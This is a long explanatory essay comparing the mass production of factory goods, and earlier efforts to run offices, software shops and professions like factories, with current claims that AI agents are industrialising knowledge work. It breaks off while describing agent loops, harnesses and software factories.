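# The industrialisation of knowledge work: whether AI does to professional work what mass production did to factory labour

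## What mass production changed in factory work

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, analysis, decisions or designs. Lawyers, programmers, researchers, accountants and writers do it. The management writer Peter Drucker coined the term "knowledge worker" in 1959, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Knowledge Worker*. *Peter Drucker's Chronicle of the Shift to Knowledge Work* (Nickols, 2012) reprints a passage from that year in which Drucker described productive work in a modern economy as "based on the mind rather than the hand". Many people now think artificial intelligence (AI) is doing to this work what mass production did to factory labour in the early twentieth century. They call the process industrialisation, some hopefully and some with dread.

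Mass production means making large volumes of a standard product by dividing the work into steps, using specialised machines and inspecting the result. In a 1926 account, the carmaker Henry Ford described the aim as "a useful commodity of standard materials, workmanship and design at a minimal cost" (quoted in *The Genesis of Mass Production at Highland Park*, Automobile and American Life, 2014).

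Mass production displaced craft production, in which one skilled person or a small team makes a product from start to finish and judges its quality. Ford's early cars were built in much the same way. The historian of technology David Nye writes in *What Was the Assembly Line?* that workmen built each car where it stood, starting with the wheels and chassis, and that every team had to know a large number of operations. They also lost a lot of time walking around a big room looking for parts.

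Five changes separate that room from the moving assembly line. Each has its own history, and some firms adopted one without the rest.

### 1. The work is divided into steps

The standard example is a pin factory. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) described a shop where ten workers split pin-making into about eighteen operations, with different workers drawing the wire, cutting it, sharpening the point and fixing the head. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith reckoned that a man working alone might not make twenty.

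That 240-fold gap somewhat understates what craft workers could produce, since Smith's lone worker has no training in the trade. When he compared nail-makers with blacksmiths who only sometimes made nails, the gap was nearer three to one.

Smith attributed the gain from dividing labour to practice at a single task, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the machines invented by workers who concentrate on one task. The mathematician Charles Babbage (1832), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, thought Smith had missed the biggest cause. Someone who makes a whole pin must have enough skill for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy steps. An employer who divides the work can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs.

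Babbage calculated the saving from dividing labour using wages in an English pin works. A boy who wound wire for the heads earned four and a half pence a day, while the man who tinned the finished pins earned six shillings, sixteen times as much. The labour in a pound of pins (about 5,500 of them) took 7.7 hours and cost just under 13 pence. If the tinner did every step at the same speed as the specialists and at his usual pay, the labour would cost 46 pence, roughly three and a half times as much. (Babbage rounded this up to three and three quarters.) The whole saving comes from paying lower wages for the less skilled steps, since nobody works any faster.

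He also thought the principle held for mental work, and his example came from France. In the 1790s the French government wanted an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, realised that he would not live to finish them even with three or four able colleagues. Then he came across Smith's chapter in a bookshop and decided to divide the work of calculating logarithms as manufacturers divided the work of making pins.

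For the mathematical tables Babbage describes, five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulae, and seven or eight people competent at calculation turned these into starting numbers. Sixty to eighty others did the rest using only addition and subtraction. Square numbers show how this is possible. The gaps between 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps always grow by 2, so anyone who can add can extend the list without knowing what a square is. Nine-tenths of the largest group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and Babbage reports that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. The finished tables filled seventeen folio volumes. The work could be divided this way because a few mathematicians had already found a procedure that required no judgement to follow.

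### 2. The product and its parts are standardised

Interchangeable parts have to fit together without a craftsman filing them, so that any axle goes on any car. The idea is much older than Ford. Nye mentions a Swedish inventor, Christopher Polhem, who made clocks this way in the 1720s. In the United States, Eli Whitney won a government contract to make weapons from interchangeable parts but could not cut metal precisely enough. American armouries and clockmakers gradually mastered the method over the nineteenth century, but for generations it cost more than older methods.

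By 1906 Ford was advertising 10,000 of every part in the car, "all exactly alike". In *How Ford built "an efficiency engine" around the Model T*, Brian Potter (2025) treats this precision as what made everything after it possible. Ford did not need to test an engine before fixing it to the chassis, because an engine correctly assembled from correct parts would work.

A manufacturer can standardise parts without standardising the whole product. Ford standardised both, making one model, the Model T, from 1908 to 1927, but General Motors in the 1920s sold a range of different-looking cars that shared components. A firm can also standardise its method of work, the quality of its output or the content of that output without standardising the other two.

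### 3. Planning is separated from doing

In a craft shop, workers decide how to do their own work. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, thought this was a mistake. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he argued that managers should gather the knowledge that workers carried in their heads, turn it into rules, select and train workers to follow those rules, and check that they did. Management would take over the tasks it was better suited to than the workers, which were mostly the thinking. This system is called scientific management, or Taylorism.

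*Knowledge-Worker Productivity* (Drucker, 1999) describes Taylor's procedure for analysing manual work. The analyst breaks a task into motions and records the effort and time each one takes. The analyst then removes the useless motions, of which there are always some, finds the easiest way to do each of the others, arranges them in a logical order, and redesigns the tools for the task. Taylor first studied the moving of sand in a foundry, where he found that the shovel was the wrong size and shape and had the wrong handle.

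Taylor's best-known case concerns men loading 92-pound bars of iron, called pigs, at Bethlehem Steel. By Taylor's account, a first-class labourer could carry a load for only 43 per cent of the day, but for 58 per cent if the pigs weighed half as much. A mathematician on Taylor's staff worked this out, and a supervisor then told the labourer when to lift and when to rest. Taylor wrote that, without this supervision, the man would have worn himself out by noon.

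All this assumes that managers can get workers' know-how onto paper. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully write it down, and some of it people would rather keep to themselves. According to Nye, the men at the Watertown Arsenal, an army weapons works, kept Taylor's system out by showing that they understood their jobs better than the experts did.

Drucker admired Taylor enormously but saw a different kind of limit in his approach. Nobody who studied manual work ever asked what the worker should be doing, because the task was always given. When a chassis and a wheel arrive, the worker puts the wheel on. In knowledge work, "What is the task?" is the main question, and people often disagree about the answer. Nurses at one hospital could not agree on whether their task was to care for patients or to satisfy the physicians. Even so, in a 1981 passage that Nickols also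 reprints, Drucker wrote that making knowledge work productive takes the same hard, systematic study that Taylor gave to shovelling sand.

### 4. Capital goes into machines that pay only at high volume

At its first Model T plant, Ford mostly used general-purpose machine tools. These can make many different parts, but someone has to reset them for each new kind, which is slow. After committing to a single model, Ford bought or built machines that each did only one job, such as painting wheels or drilling the holes in a cylinder block. By 1914 the new Highland Park factory in Detroit held 15,000 machine tools, by Potter's count.

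Ford then introduced the moving line. Until April 1913, one worker at a bench assembled a whole flywheel magneto (the part that produced the spark for the engine) in about 20 minutes. Ford's managers put the workers in a row, gave each one small action and had them slide the piece along. Assembly time fell to 13 minutes, and within a year to five.

The same treatment cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from 12.5 hours in the summer of 1913 to 2 hours and 38 minutes by December, according to *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025). By April 1914 a chassis took 93 minutes of labour, though finished cars left the factory much more often than every 93 minutes. The jobs took almost no time to learn, and so many men quit that Ford roughly doubled the wage, to $5 a day.

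The moving assembly line probably gets more credit than it deserves. Nye points out that output per worker almost doubled in 1911, two years before the line was introduced, because of divided work, precise parts, single-purpose machines and a layout that followed the order of production. He adds that judging the line by final assembly overstates its benefit, since the savings in making the parts were smaller.

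Even so, the combined effect was large. In 1914 Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, while all the other American carmakers together made 286,770 with 66,350. That is about twenty cars per worker against about four, although the Model T was simpler than nearly all its rivals' cars.

### 5. Checking becomes a separate job

A craftsman judges the work as it goes along. Once a dozen people each do one step, nobody sees the whole thing through, and verification (checking that output is correct and fit for use before anyone relies on it) becomes a separate job. In the pin works Babbage described, the workers who fixed the heads spoiled about one pin in a hundred, and women picked out the bad ones afterwards. De Prony had two workshops do the same calculations separately so that each checked the other, which doubled the labour. Babbage counted the cost of verification as part of a product's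 price, and an employer who wants a low price has reason to spend less on checking.

Ford reduced inspection by making parts so precisely that some tests became unnecessary. Researchers at the Bell telephone company found a more general way to reduce it, by checking a sample and using statistics to interpret the results. NIST, the US standards institute, dates the start of this method to 16 May 1924, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories circulated a memorandum with a sketch of what became the control chart. In the memorandum, which The Deming Institute's *The First Control Chart* reproduces, Shewhart offered the chart to the company's inspectors as a way to judge whether a change in the measured value was significant.

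In the control chart's usual form today, an inspector draws n items at regular intervals and plots the fraction that are defective. The chart has limits at p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the long-run average fraction defective. If a line averages 2 per cent defective and the inspector draws 400 pieces, the square root is 0.7 per cent and the upper limit is 4.1 per cent. Sixteen defective pieces (4 per cent) could be chance, but twenty (5 per cent) are a reason to stop and look for a cause, such as a worn tool.

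Two of Shewhart's colleagues, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, developed sampling inspection, in which the buyer or the factory accepts or rejects an entire batch after inspecting a few of its pieces. Most pieces in an accepted batch therefore ship uninspected.

Inspecting a sample is reasonable only because the pieces are so alike that a few hundred telephone parts are good evidence about the next ten thousand from the same machines. The method is harder to apply to knowledge work if Drucker is right about quality. In manual work, he argued, quality is a minimum standard and the aim is to cut the output that falls below it, whereas in most knowledge work quality is "the essence of the output". A sampling plan can enforce a minimum standard, but it is much less clear what it could do for a teacher, whom Drucker would judge by how many pupils learn anything.

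### Why volume and standardisation need each other

Suppose a special machine costs F and makes Q units over its life, and each unit costs v in labour and materials. The total cost per unit is then v + F/Q. The machine is worth buying only if it lowers v by more than F/Q, and that depends almost entirely on Q.

In 1916 Ford spent $180,000 on a custom machine for making pistons. Spread over the 260,722 cars of 1914, that comes to 69 cents a car. Packard, which built expensive cars, made 2,984 of them in 1914, and for Packard the same machine would have added $60 to each. (The machine never worked, as it happens, and Ford threw it out into the yard. A company with that many cars to spread the loss over could afford to.)

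Q counts only the units that the machine can make without changes. A second model with its own parts needs its own machines and assembly line, which adds a second F. Nye gives furniture as an example of an industry where Q stayed too small. Its makers knew many of the methods later used in the assembly line, but buyers wanted variety and styles changed often, so no design lasted long enough to pay for special machinery. Standardisation makes Q large, which makes the machines affordable. The lower price then attracts more buyers, which raises Q further.

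Dividing the work also requires volume, even without machines. In Babbage's table, the man who cuts the pin heads spends 0.04 hours on each pound of pins and the woman who fixes them on spends four hours, so one cutter can supply a hundred headers. To keep him busy for the twelve-hour day that the wages imply, the factory would have to sell more than a million and a half pins a day. A smaller factory pays workers for idle time or gives them more than one task. Babbage concluded that any factory whose number of workers is not a multiple of the ideal team will produce at a higher cost.

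Mass production depends on demand that already exists or is at least within reach. Nye thinks that if Americans had wanted only 50,000 new cars a year, artisan carmakers might have gone on supplying them. Ford likewise said in 1926 that mass production first requires a capacity for mass consumption.

### What buyers gained and gave up

Buyers benefited mainly from a much lower price. The Model T cost $850 at its launch and $360 by 1916. Eli and colleagues find that its inflation-adjusted price fell by about half between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921. The cars were also consistent, so any replacement part fitted. Potter puts the upkeep of a Model T at about $100 a year, compared with $1,500 for other cars.

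Buyers gave up fit and variety. The first Model Ts came in grey, red or green depending on the body. From 1914 to 1925 they came only in black, because no other enamel dried fast enough for the new system, according to Invention & Technology's *Unplanned Obsolescence*. The article's broader criticism is that mass production froze the design. Nearly all other American cars had electric starters by 1916, but Ford did not fit them to all Model Ts until 1926. Nye thinks this criticism is overstated, and counts more than a hundred design changes a month in 1913, though nearly all were too small for a customer to notice. Around 5,000 accessories were also on sale for owners who wanted a less standard Ford.

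Many of the people who put up with the Model T's black paint and hand crank may otherwise have had no car. In 1909 a state with 10 per cent higher income had about 16 per cent more cars per head, as expected of a luxury. By 1919 the difference was about 3 per cent, too small to tell apart from zero, and some of the highest rates of ownership were in the richer farm states. Eli and colleagues take this as a sign that the Model T brought in new buyers instead of taking sales from other makes. Their evidence is correlations across states and counties, and they claim only that the Model T was part of the explanation.

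### Five changes under one word

Writers often run these changes together, and experts still disagree about how they relate. Drucker called Ford's assembly line an extension of Taylor's principles. Nye thinks the two had very little in common, since Taylor designed better shovels while Ford replaced shovelling with cranes and moving belts. The car industry's record mostly supports Nye. Packard had Taylor's system in place by 1914 but turned out fewer than one car per worker that year. Packards were far more elaborate than Fords, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good the system was, but it does show that a firm could separate planning from doing without becoming a mass producer. Rivals who bought some of Ford's machines did not get his results either. By an estimate that Eli and colleagues cite, Chevrolet did not roughly match Ford's unit costs until 1926 or 1927.

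"Industrialisation" can therefore mean any of the five changes, and much of the disagreement about AI and professional work comes from people meaning different ones. Someone who says that AI is industrialising law might mean that contracts are getting cheap to produce in bulk, that they are all starting to read the same, that firms now set the methods their junior lawyers follow, or that lawyers spend their days checking drafts they did not write. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a study that found contracts growing more alike would not show whether any firm had split up its lawyers' jobs.

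## Earlier attempts to run offices and professions like factories

Managers brought factory methods into the office within a few years of Taylor's book, and they have since tried them on one kind of knowledge work after another. Each attempt before generative AI adopted only some of the five changes. Standardisation mostly worked where cases were similar and results were easy to check, but it stalled where every case differed or where the hard part was working out what to produce.

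### Typists

William Henry Leffingwell led the movement to apply the Taylor system to offices in the United States, and his *Scientific office management* (1917) collected results from offices that had adopted it. Margery Davies (1982), in *Woman's Place is at the Typewriter*, a history of American office work up to 1930, describes a mail-order firm that received about 60,000 letters and orders a year and filed them under twenty divisions of the alphabet. Finding one order could mean going through 3,000 papers. The firm moved to a file with two hundred divisions and put its mailing list on cards, which saved about $3,000 a year without splitting up any jobs.

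Other offices relied on one person's memory. One shipping clerk had kept customers' delivery instructions in his head for twenty years and occasionally sent goods by the wrong route. His manager eventually persuaded him to file the instructions where other people could look them up.

Leffingwell wanted to control the work in much finer detail. He told typists how to sit, how to insert the paper and how many words to memorise at each glance. He calculated that an office handling 1,000 sets of papers a day could lose 300 to 600 minutes by pinning them badly, because each reader had to unpin and repin them.

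His typists averaged 127 square inches of typing an hour. The managers set a standard of 200 and offered the typists, who earned $7 to $15 a week, ten cents extra for every hour at that rate. The typists all thought the standard was too high, even after the managers gave them two twenty-minute breaks a day. The managers then offered one of the slower typists a dollar for her first hour at 200. She won it the next day, and one by one the others followed until the rate became normal.

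This is Leffingwell's own account, and he built his reputation promoting the method. The result is still believable for typing, because a square inch of typing is easy to count and takes about the same effort whatever the letter is about. Another office applied Babbage's principle by having an office boy stack the paper and carbon sheets, so that typists only typed. Davies sees these changes as a transfer of control from clerks to managers, as the Marxist writer Harry Braverman had in 1974.

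The movement reached fewer offices than its literature suggests. Many firms had barely changed by 1930, and the reformers mostly left private secretaries alone. The sociologist David Lockwood thought most English offices were still largely unaffected in 1958, though Davies believes Lockwood underestimated the effect, at least for the United States.

The idea returned in 1970 under the name "word processing", which then meant moving typing and dictation into a central pool. IBM promoted it, and the trade magazine *Administrative Management* compared it to Ford's assembly line. Its supporters cited findings that a secretary might spend only 19 per cent of her time typing and proofreading, and promised speed-ups of 500 to 1,000 per cent. In early 1975, according to EDP Analyzer (1977), the US General Services Administration recommended that every federal agency look into setting up a word processing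 centre.

The price of the machines was a large part of the case for pooling typists. In 1972 an IBM typewriter that recorded on magnetic tape cost $7,875. A secretary who typed for a fifth of the day would have left it idle the rest of the time. A pool spread the cost over more typing, as long production runs spread the cost of Ford's single-purpose machines. Pooling was hard on the operators. One in Evanston, Illinois, complained to a trade magazine that she had the lowest salary in the office, that colleagues regarded the operators as part of the machines, and that two-thirds of them had left in a year. She also expected the new machines to cause endless rewriting.

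Once personal computers made machines cheap enough to leave idle, typing moved from the typing pool back to departmental secretaries, and by the 1990s many managers and professionals were typing their own letters. Even though typing was uniform and easy to check, this division of labour lasted only as long as the equipment was expensive.

### Service without discretion

Theodore Levitt, a marketing professor at Harvard, made the most influential case for running services like factories in two *Harvard Business Review* articles, published in 1972 and 1976. Service businesses had largely relied on craft production until the late 1960s, according to Kolesar in *Creating Customer Value Through Industrialized Intimacy*. Levitt blamed their managers for thinking of service as servitude and for responding to bad service by trying to improve the person instead of the system. "Discretion is the enemy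 of order, standardization and quality," he wrote, as quoted in *strategy+business*.

His model was McDonald's, where a specially shaped scoop puts the right portion of chips in every bag, so the worker doesn't have to judge the amount. This approach combines standard parts and a standard product with single-purpose equipment and planning by head office. It also requires customers to choose from a short menu, so orders are nearly the same before cooking starts.

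*“Lean” service* (1998) defended Levitt's approach with the examples of Taco Bell, Southwest Airlines and a Canadian hospital, but acknowledged that researchers and people in the industry commonly challenged it. Kolesar objected that serving customers well requires customisation, empathy and a deep understanding of their needs.

The scripted call centre is the most lasting result of this way of thinking in office work. Agents follow a script, and supervisors time their calls and listen to some of them. This works well for calls about lost bank cards, because thousands of callers have the same problem and the bank can easily see whether it has cancelled a card. It works much less well for callers with unusual problems, who may have to ring again. A company that measures output in calls answered will count the second call as more output.

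### Software factories

Software was an odd candidate for mass production, because copying a finished program costs almost nothing. In *Mass Produced Software Components*, a talk to a NATO conference in 1968, Douglas McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories complained that programmers were "the crofters" while hardware makers were the industrialists (McIlroy, 1969). He wanted to borrow the interchangeable part from industry. He thought programmers starting a new system should ask which existing mechanism to use, but they asked which one to build.

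His example was a routine for calculating the sine of an angle. Customers might want any of ten levels of precision, two number formats, five ranges of angle and three degrees of protection against bad input, which makes 300 versions. A company that wrote them one at a time would go broke, so he proposed generating nearly all of them automatically from a few adjustable models. Mass production in software would thus mean making many variants of a product, rather than many identical copies as Ford had.

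The same year, Robert Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, proposed a "software factory" in which programmers would do all their work inside one computer system, with standard tools and records that managers could use for planning. (The phrase now often refers to teams of AI agents that write code.) General Electric left the computer business in 1970. According to Cusumano's *The Software Factory* (1992), McIlroy's parts industry also met doubts, because it seemed too hard to write modules that would run efficiently on every kind of system, and nobody knew how to catalogue them so that other programmers could find them.

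System Development Corporation (SDC), a Californian defence contractor, opened the first American software factory in the mid-1970s with about 200 programmers. Managers at the customer's site specified each system, then three groups in the factory designed, wrote and tested the programs. The factory handled about ten projects, and SDC's managers said that all but one finished on time and within budget. That claim is hard to check, because a manager interviewed for *System Development Corporation* (Cusumano, 1988) said that nobody was keeping accurate statistics by 1977.

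The exception was a command system for the Los Angeles police. SDC's engineers did not know police work, and writing the specification took at least a year longer than planned, which left factory programmers with nothing to do. John Munson, who ran the factory, said it had made gaps in a customer's requirements much easier to see, but "we didn't solve the basic problem."

Air defence was very different. By Munson's figures, the programs for SDC's first system, SAGE, cost more than $100 million, and those for its successor about $30 million. A later system for Morocco cost $3.5 million, and one for Thailand needed almost no new code. SDC could reuse its designs because air defence hardly changed from one country to the next, and it could also reuse Morocco's code in Thailand because the two systems ran on compatible computers. Munson estimated that design and testing each made up about 40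 per cent of a system's cost, so reusing a design saved a lot of money even when SDC had to rewrite the code.

SDC let the factory lapse in 1978. It had too few large contracts to keep a permanent staff busy, and it never required its project managers to send work there. Many preferred their own teams at the customer's site, and programmers disliked handing over a design for someone else to finish. Munson thought their objection was reasonable. Someone writing software for a bank has to understand how a bank works, and some of that understanding is lost when another person takes over unfinished work and needs it explained.

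The Japanese computer makers Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu ran software factories for much longer. Hitachi founded its factory in 1969 and spent most of a decade working out standard methods before it invested heavily in tools. The share of its projects that reached the quality-assurance department behind schedule fell from more than 72 per cent in 1970 to an average of about 12 per cent between 1975 and 1985.

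Toshiba's factory wrote control software for power stations and other industrial plants, and each job resembled the last. Managers accepted productivity targets they could meet only by reusing old work, and programmers had to deposit reusable modules in a shared library every month. Output rose from 1,390 lines of delivered code per person per month in 1976 to about 3,100 in 1985.

Reuse accounts for most of that increase. By 1985, 48 per cent of the delivered code came from existing programs, up from 13 per cent in 1979. That leaves about 1,600 new lines per person per month. If the reuse rate in 1976 was between 0 and 13 per cent, programmers in 1985 were writing only about a sixth to a third more new code than in 1976. Toshiba was selling the same work repeatedly, much as McIlroy had hoped, although it mostly reused the parts within one factory.

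Fujitsu's software factory is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Fujitsu set it up in 1977 with about 100 people to convert existing programs to run on new machines. That worked well, so the company added 200 more people to write new programs from specifications drawn up elsewhere. Separating specification from programming failed on many of these projects because programmers needed close contact with customers or access to confidential information. Fujitsu then let factory staff do more of the design. The factory eventually handled about 75 per cent of the company's conversion work but only about 20 per cent of its new applications.

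Converting an existing program suits a factory because the old program defines what the new one has to do, and anyone can check the result by running both. With a new application, somebody first has to find out what the customer wants. More than thirty years later, *Software Development Industrialization by Process-Centered Style* (Watanabe and Maruyama, 2010) still listed separating design from manufacture among the issues under study at a Fujitsu subsidiary.

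Cusumano returned to the subject in 2005 in *The Puzzle of Japanese Software*, which compared 27 Japanese and 31 American projects. In the year after delivery, customers of the Japanese projects reported a median of 0.02 defects per thousand lines of code, against 0.40 for the American ones. Yet 82 per cent of Japan's software revenue in 2003 came from custom work, and apart from video games the country exported few finished software products. Cusumano listed several possible reasons, including a long attachment to mainframe computers and incompatible standards, and wondered whether a preoccupation with zero defects also discouraged experiment. The factories had learned to meet a minimum standard of quality, but it is less clear that they made software people elsewhere wanted.

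### Hernias and contracts

The Canadian hospital cited in defence of Levitt was Shouldice, near Toronto, which repairs hernias and does very little else. It uses much the same operation on nearly everyone and asks overweight patients to lose weight first. In a 2016 paper in the *Canadian Journal of Surgery*, Malik and colleagues followed 235,192 people in Ontario who had a first planned groin hernia repair between 1993 and 2007. The hernia came back in 1.15 per cent of Shouldice patients, against 4.79 per cent at the busiest general hospitals and 5.21 per cent at the least busy.

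General hospitals with more hernia patients did only slightly better than those with few, so volume alone explains little of Shouldice's advantage. Some of the advantage probably comes from the choice of patients. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and income, but not for weight. Choosing patients is also part of how the hospital works, because one standard operation gives reliable results only if the patients are reasonably alike. The result is easy to check by seeing whether the hernia comes back.

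Drucker described a looser arrangement among about 25 orthopaedic surgeons in an American city. They shared operating rooms, which they kept in use ten hours a day, and agreed on standard tools. Every three months, three of them reviewed all the operations the others had done. Drucker said the group did almost four times as much work at half the cost, with better results in knee and shoulder replacements, but he named no source for these figures. Each surgeon kept full control of his or her own patients, and the group never adopted Taylor's separation of planning from doing.

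The best-known account of industrialisation in law comes from Richard Susskind, a British writer on lawyers and technology. His 2008 book *The End of Lawyers?* describes legal work moving through five stages. Work is bespoke when a lawyer drafts an employment contract from nothing for one client, and standardised when the firm uses a template and a checklist. It is systematised when the lawyer answers questions in software that assembles the contract, and packaged when the firm offers that system to clients to use themselves. It is commoditised when many suppliers offer much the same contract online and the price falls towards zero.

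Susskind expected clients who wanted to pay less to push work along this path, and he thought lawyers overestimated how much of their work was bespoke. His argument is a forecast and a way of sorting legal work, and unlike the hernia study, it has no outcome data. In *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) he divided litigation into nine tasks, from document review to strategy and advocacy, and argued that many of them did not need a traditional law firm. The argument is most convincing for parts of a job such as document review, which can follow a written procedure and be checked by having a second reader review a sample. Litigation strategy is hard to judge even after the verdict, because nobody sees how another strategy would have done.

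A template can also be wrong for the case. An employment contract, for example, can be flawless and still be wrong for a worker who is legally self-employed. A client who uses the software without a lawyer has to notice this mistake.

### "What is the task?"

In a 1999 article, Drucker offered an explanation for this mixed record. In manual work the task is already settled, but in knowledge work someone has to define it first, and he thought only the workers themselves could do that. He saw disagreement about what the work is for as a bigger problem than measuring its quality. He compared two drug companies whose research departments got completely different results because one aimed for steady improvements to existing products and the other for breakthroughs, a choice that a time study could not have settled.

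The contrast with manual work is slightly overstated, because Ford also faced a hard decision about what car to make. But it settled on the Model T in 1908 and kept it, with adjustments, until 1927. The decision was part of the fixed cost F in the earlier formula, which Ford could spread over millions of cars. The Los Angeles police system was a single order, so that order had to cover the full cost of specifying it. Factory methods are hardest to apply to knowledge work when somebody has to define the task afresh for each client, and much easier when one definition will do for thousands.

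Drucker thought Taylor's methods applied to knowledge workers, but only once the task was clear, and only to part of the job. A surgeon facing a brain aneurysm needs hours of expert diagnosis, but the operation itself consists of repetitive manual steps that surgeons study and practise much as Taylor's workers did. The same was true of nursing. The hospital nurses who had disagreed about their task agreed completely about what got in its way, such as paperwork and arranging flowers, and the hospital gave those chores to a lower-paid clerk. Drucker reports that nurses' time at the bedside more than doubled within four months, though again he cites no data.

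His fullest example is the men who installed and repaired home telephones for the American company AT&T in the 1920s. By his account, the company took about five years, until 1925, to realise that their task was to satisfy the customer, and it learned this by asking the men. It trained them in the one right way to do the manual steps, but it also taught them how the telephone system worked and let them decide where and how to connect each telephone. The company considered giving installation and repair to different men, but it turned out to be better for the same man to do both.

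The company took several more years to work out how to judge the quality of the work, because each installer worked alone and nobody could supervise him. It first sent supervisors to look at perhaps every twentieth or thirtieth job, which annoyed both installers and customers. It then counted complaints, but found that only extremely unhappy customers complained. Finally, each installer checked his own work by phoning the customer a week or so after a visit to ask whether everything was all right.

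## The case that AI is industrialising knowledge work

Earlier factory methods stalled in offices where every case was different. People who think AI changes this point out that a language model, unlike a call-centre script, can handle such varied work. Farsight's *ChatGPT and the Mass Production of Office Work* reports that some commentators saw the start of a "mass production moment for white collar work" soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

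Two later essays set out the argument in full. *The rise of industrial software* (Loy, 2025) argues that skilled programmers have been the main expense in software, and that their cost and scarcity have limited how much of it anyone could make. AI coding loosens both limits, and Loy expects people to end up overseeing the process, checking quality and tuning the machinery.

Jeannot (2026) makes the same case for science in *The Industrialization of Research*. Jeannot, who works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, calls the parallel with the industrial revolutions structural. In the craft model, one researcher picks a question, designs an approach, runs the experiments, interprets the results and defends them, using judgement at every step. In the pipeline model, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting) handle the hypotheses, experiments,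 analysis and validation, while people supervise.

Jeannot lists eighteen parallels. Seven are gains, three could go either way and eight are costs. These are some of them:

| | Industrial Revolution | Research with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output (gain) | Far more goods per worker | Far more results per researcher |
| Speed (gain) | Weeks become hours | Years from hypothesis to result become days |
| Access (gain) | More people can afford the goods | Non-specialists can produce scientific results |
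| Role (either way) | Craftsman becomes machine operator | Scientist becomes supervisor of AI |
| Variety (either way) | Products become uniform | Approaches may become uniform |
| Tacit knowledge (cost) | On-the-job training replaces apprenticeship | Fewer students grow into mentors |
| Understanding (cost) | Workers lose sight of the whole process | Researchers may not understand their results |
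| Ownership (cost) | A few people own the factories | A few firms own the AI infrastructure |

The right-hand column is mostly forecast, and Jeannot offers no measurements for it. He also thinks the industrial revolution left intellectual labour intact, which seems to conflict with the examples of de Prony's calculators and Leffingwell's typists. His point about scope is stronger. De Prony's calculators needed a fixed procedure, whereas an AI agent can start without one. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had taken a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a combinatorics problem that he had been working on for several weeks.

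### Cheaper work and Jevons's paradox

The first step in the argument is that AI lowers the cost of a unit of work, because a trained model costs very little to use one more time. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, therefore expects prices for translation, drafting, illustration and even programming to fall as the prices of factory goods did. According to Kinkead's *Disposable Software*, Claude can write a simple record-keeping application for less than $100 in usage fees, when the same application would have cost $5,000 to $50,000 a few years ago. Kinkead admits that the result is generic and very hard to maintain, but thinks it is good enough for many businesses.

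Packard could not have justified buying a piston machine like Ford's, but a lawyer working alone can rent the same AI model as a firm of thousands. Farsight compares this to giving every English textile artisan a power loom and a way to sell the cloth, and suggests that comparisons with the past may start to fail here.

The next step in the argument concerns demand. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently can raise the total amount burned, because efficient engines make coal power cheaper and people then find many more uses for it. Loy expects this effect, known as Jevons's paradox, to apply to software too.

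Whether the paradox holds depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose the labour in a program halves and its price halves too. If buyers then want three times as many programs, total labour rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). If they want only one and a half times as many, total labour falls by a quarter. More generally, if the cost falls to a fraction c of its old level and the price elasticity of demand is e, total labour is multiplied by c^(1 − e). This is greater than 1 only when e is greater than 1, meaning that demand grows by a larger factor than the cost falls.

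Loy's argument mostly depends on a weaker claim, that cheaper software leads to more software. This holds if demand responds to price at all, and it already seems to be true. Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, reports that people were creating 40 per cent more new websites than a year earlier and nearly 50 per cent more iPhone apps, after years of flat numbers. These figures don't show whether the extra apps are useful, or whether programmers' employment will hold steady, which requires the stronger condition.

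### Competing on volume

Loy thinks cheap production pushes sellers towards junk, because junk "maximises volume, margin, and reach". Industrial printing led to paperback genre fiction, and industrial farming led to ultraprocessed food. He expects AI coding to lead to "disposable software", which people make without planning to maintain or even understand it.

The link between volume and low quality is the weakest step in Loy's argument. The Model T was the most famous mass-produced object of its time, and it was cheaper to maintain than its rivals. Griffith, in *Eight Software Markets That AI Will Transform Differently*, adds that industrialisation fed billions of people and spared them backbreaking work. Loy picked examples where volume and low quality went together, but in other cases they didn't. Software may still be closer to his examples than to Ford's car, since a buyer can see straight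 away whether a program runs but may need months to find out how hard it is to change.

Cheap tools also make it easier to copy a competitor. Kinkead points out that a rival can reproduce in an afternoon a prototype that was built in a weekend. A company's advantage then has to come from something harder to copy, such as software built around its own data and ways of working.

Kinkead and Makrehchi both conclude that the middle of the market will disappear, leaving cheap standard goods and expensive bespoke ones. Makrehchi calls this the barbell effect. Kinkead gives the example of bookcases. IKEA's Billy costs $79, and one that a master carpenter builds to fit the room starts at $5,000. A $500 bookcase is only slightly better than the Billy, so few people have a reason to buy it. Kinkead thinks the equivalent in software is the $30,000 "custom" website that is really a standard template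 with some styling changes. For Makrehchi, the threatened middle is routine drafting, analysis and support, while high-stakes legal advice and strategic consulting keep their price.

The pattern is plausible for the $30,000 website, but Kinkead is wrong to present it as a general law of industrialisation ("the middle always dies"). General Motors thrived in the 1920s on cars priced between a Ford and a hand-built luxury model, because sharing parts made moderate variety cheap. AI might do the same for professional work. If a lawyer can adapt a good draft to a client in twenty minutes, a moderately customised contract at a mid-range price could become easier to sell.

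### Inside an AI software factory

Programmers have taken the factory idea further than any other profession. Large volumes of work are manageable only if machines can both do and check the work, and somebody has to specify it precisely enough for that. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes the system in three layers. A loop is one agent repeating a job (gather information, act, check the result) until some condition is met. A harness is everything around the loop, including the isolated computer it runs on, its tools, its memory and the tests that determine when it has finished. A software factory runs many loops at once on a shared queue of work.

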